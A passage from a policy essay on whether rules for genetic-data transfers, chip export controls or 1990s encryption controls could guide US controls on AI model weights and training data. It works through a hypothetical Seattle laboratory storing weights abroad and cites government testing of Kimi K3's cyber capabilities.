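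A gap of a few months can still be large. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 together (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). McGuire describes the same result as a lag of about six months.

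These figures suggest that a control on a particular model's weights would lose most of its competitive purpose within a year. Controls could still be useful, though, because the gap might change under different rules. If Chinese developers depend on American chips and on answers from American models, as McGuire believes, cutting them off from both could leave them further behind.

### One laboratory under three systems

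Suppose an AI laboratory in Seattle has trained a closed model that is very good at designing proteins and finding software flaws. The laboratory wants to store a copy of the weights in a commercial data centre in Singapore and employ three engineers: a Chinese citizen living in Seattle, a Chinese citizen living in Shanghai and a Brazilian living in São Paulo. It plans to sell remote access to customers in France and China, and to publish the weights a year later.

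The model contains no personal data, so none of the three systems for genetic data, as written, would cover it. The table shows what their methods would allow if the US government applied them to weights.

| | Chinese-style licence | DSP-style ban by recipient | EHDS-style secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in Singapore | Allowed after approval, with a backup for the government | Allowed if the operator isn't a covered person | Allowed if officials trust Singapore's protection |
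| Foreign engineers | Allowed if officials approve their access | Seattle and São Paulo allowed, Shanghai banned | Allowed if the permit names them, but they can't take the weights away |
| Remote access | Unclear, because the Chinese rules don't settle whether remote use is a transfer | France allowed; China banned if using the model counts as access | Allowed for approved users, with checks on the answers |
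| Publication | Allowed after approval | Allowed, because nobody pays | Banned unless officials judge the weights harmless |
| Who checks | A government authority, in advance | The laboratory itself, with audits of some deals | The operator and a public access body |
| Main weakness | Delay | Middlemen and free release | Distillation and cost |

The licence gives officials the most information, because the laboratory has to explain its plans before anything leaves the country. It is also slow, since a Chinese research licence can take more than a month and a leading model may be ahead for only a few months.

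Changes to models would make this worse. Most of Peking University Cancer Hospital's approvals were for changes to existing projects, and AI developers alter their models far more often than hospitals alter clinical trials. Giving the government a backup would also be riskier with weights than with genomes, because the copy would be a working model as well as a record of what left the country, and thieves would have another target.

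The ban by recipient would be the easiest for the laboratory to follow. The laboratory could hire the Brazilian and the Chinese citizen in Seattle, both of whom the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have excluded (unless the Chinese citizen was a permanent US resident). But the ban would leave weights in the Singapore data centre exposed, because the DSP generally lets a foreign cloud company employ administrators in China, and an administrator with the right access could copy a weights file in a few hours. A version for weights would have to cover the data centre's staff and security, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do.

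A rule controlling AI models would also have to specify whether using a model counts as access to it. If it does, an AI laboratory would have to turn away Chinese customers, but they could still buy access through a French company. The French company's promise not to resell access would be hard to enforce because its queries would look much like any other customer's.

The secure environment is closest to how developers of closed models already work. The European system adds an outside body that decides who gets access and checks what comes out. Staff can review a few tables a week for a medical researcher, but they can't read millions of chatbot answers a day, so software would have to do most of the checking. Taking months to approve each user would also ruin a commercial service.

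Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting how much dangerous biological data each user can take and setting automatic alerts for unusual behaviour. The same measures could slow distillation, though a determined company could spread its questions over many accounts. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that secure research environments haven't yet handled large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters. The Seattle laboratory would also have a conflict of interest, because it would run the environment that restricts its own sales.

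Publication matters more than the other three plans together. If the laboratory is free to publish the weights after a year, careful rules on Singapore and the engineers protect them only until then. A year may give defenders enough time to fix software flaws, but it does little to protect against a new pathogen.

### Public, licensed and hazardous training data

Most of the text that language models learn from is on the public web, where a developer in any country can collect it. A rule that stopped American companies from exporting copies of public pages would cost them money without preventing anyone from getting the pages.

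The work developers do on training data is worth more than the raw text. Epoch AI thinks better data, including text written by other models, may account for much of the recent progress in AI, and leading developers spend billions of dollars on it. A cleaned and labelled dataset is more like a trade secret than a web page. A government could require a licence to export it, but officials would struggle to decide when ordinary text had become valuable enough to control.

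Companies also license data that isn't freely available, such as news archives, medical records and answers written by specialists. The seller knows the buyer, so conditions on transfer work better here. A contract can forbid resale to certain countries, as the DSP requires for sales of genomes to other foreigners, and privacy law already covers any personal records. But once the buyer has a copy, the seller will rarely find out if the buyer breaks the contract.

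Data prepared for a weapon is easier to classify than general training data. SIPRI notes that many arms producers collect and label their own datasets or commission them, so the purpose is fairly clear from the file. SIPRI suggests adding specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to control lists, with technical descriptions that would help exporters classify the data used to develop those technologies.

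Hazardous biological datasets are the best match for genetic data law because they are small, expensive to make, and produced by laboratories that officials can identify. They also affect what a model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left virus proteins out of its training data.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules based on objective facts, such as the family of virus, the properties measured and the amount of data. Researchers would classify their work before they start, and an oversight committee would review the decision. These rules would resemble China's list of protected families and its numerical limits more than a test of whether software is "specially designed" for a weapon. They also suggest hiding identifying marks in datasets so that officials can trace a leak,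 though they concede that it is technically difficult to make the marks survive later edits.

Controls on this data could reduce the need for controls on models. If nobody can easily get the measurements that would make an open biology model dangerous, its developer can publish it with less risk. This protection is lost if other countries release similar data.

### The best case for borrowing from genetic data law

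Data laws, including those that cover genetic data, have dealt with continuous access for years, while export law handles it badly. Hoefer points out that export controls developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas customers can query an AI model at any time. The DSP and European privacy law can both apply when someone views data remotely, even if no file is transferred.

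The DSP's approach also offers more choices than requiring a licence for every foreigner. A government could ban access for the most dangerous recipients, allow it for others under set security measures, and leave everyone else unrestricted. If the June 2026 order had used the DSP's tests of residence, employer and ownership, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving American hospitals and most foreign customers.

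The weakness of this case is that people can misuse a model without ever looking at its weights, whereas they have to learn what data contains to misuse it. A user can get dangerous help from a model even when it runs in a perfectly secure environment. The borrowed rules would govern who may use the model and where its weights may go, but the developer would still have to stop approved users from misusing it.

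### Are chips or encryption better guides?

Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, so officials can track new chips from the start. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, and proposes gathering large groups of chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor. Barnett would also limit research that makes training more efficient. A government might have to go that far to keep a limit on computing meaningful.

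Running a model takes chips, as training it does. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so even people who download it for free need specialised chips, nearly all of which American companies design. McGuire therefore argues for restricting China's access to computing power, since the United States probably can't stop distillation completely.

The White House also says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, the chip controls failed in an important case, although the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 is meant to prevent this kind of remote use. Better methods also let developers get the same result with fewer chips each year. Barnett warns that controls on computing would stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Chip controls are a good guide to slowing the training of new models, but they offer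 little guidance on containing weights that someone has already stolen or published.

Encryption is a better precedent for published weights. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export ordinary commercial software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Faster computers made that threshold obsolete, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days. Strong encryption programs spread over the internet, and foreign companies sold their own, so the US government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

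Encryption controls are a close parallel to a fixed computing threshold, but encryption was much easier to recreate from scratch. One good programmer could write a strong encryption program, while a leading AI model takes thousands of chips and a large team. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore strong evidence against trying to recall published weights, but weaker evidence against protecting unpublished ones.

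A government can also control what people do with a model instead of the model itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that US law already forbids Americans anywhere in the world to support the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons without permission. The ban applies even if they use a foreign or open-source model, and it doesn't require a computing threshold. It is also easier to defend under the First Amendment, because it restricts conduct, not publication. But it doesn't bind a foreigner abroad who uses a foreign model, and it depends on someone learning what the user intends.
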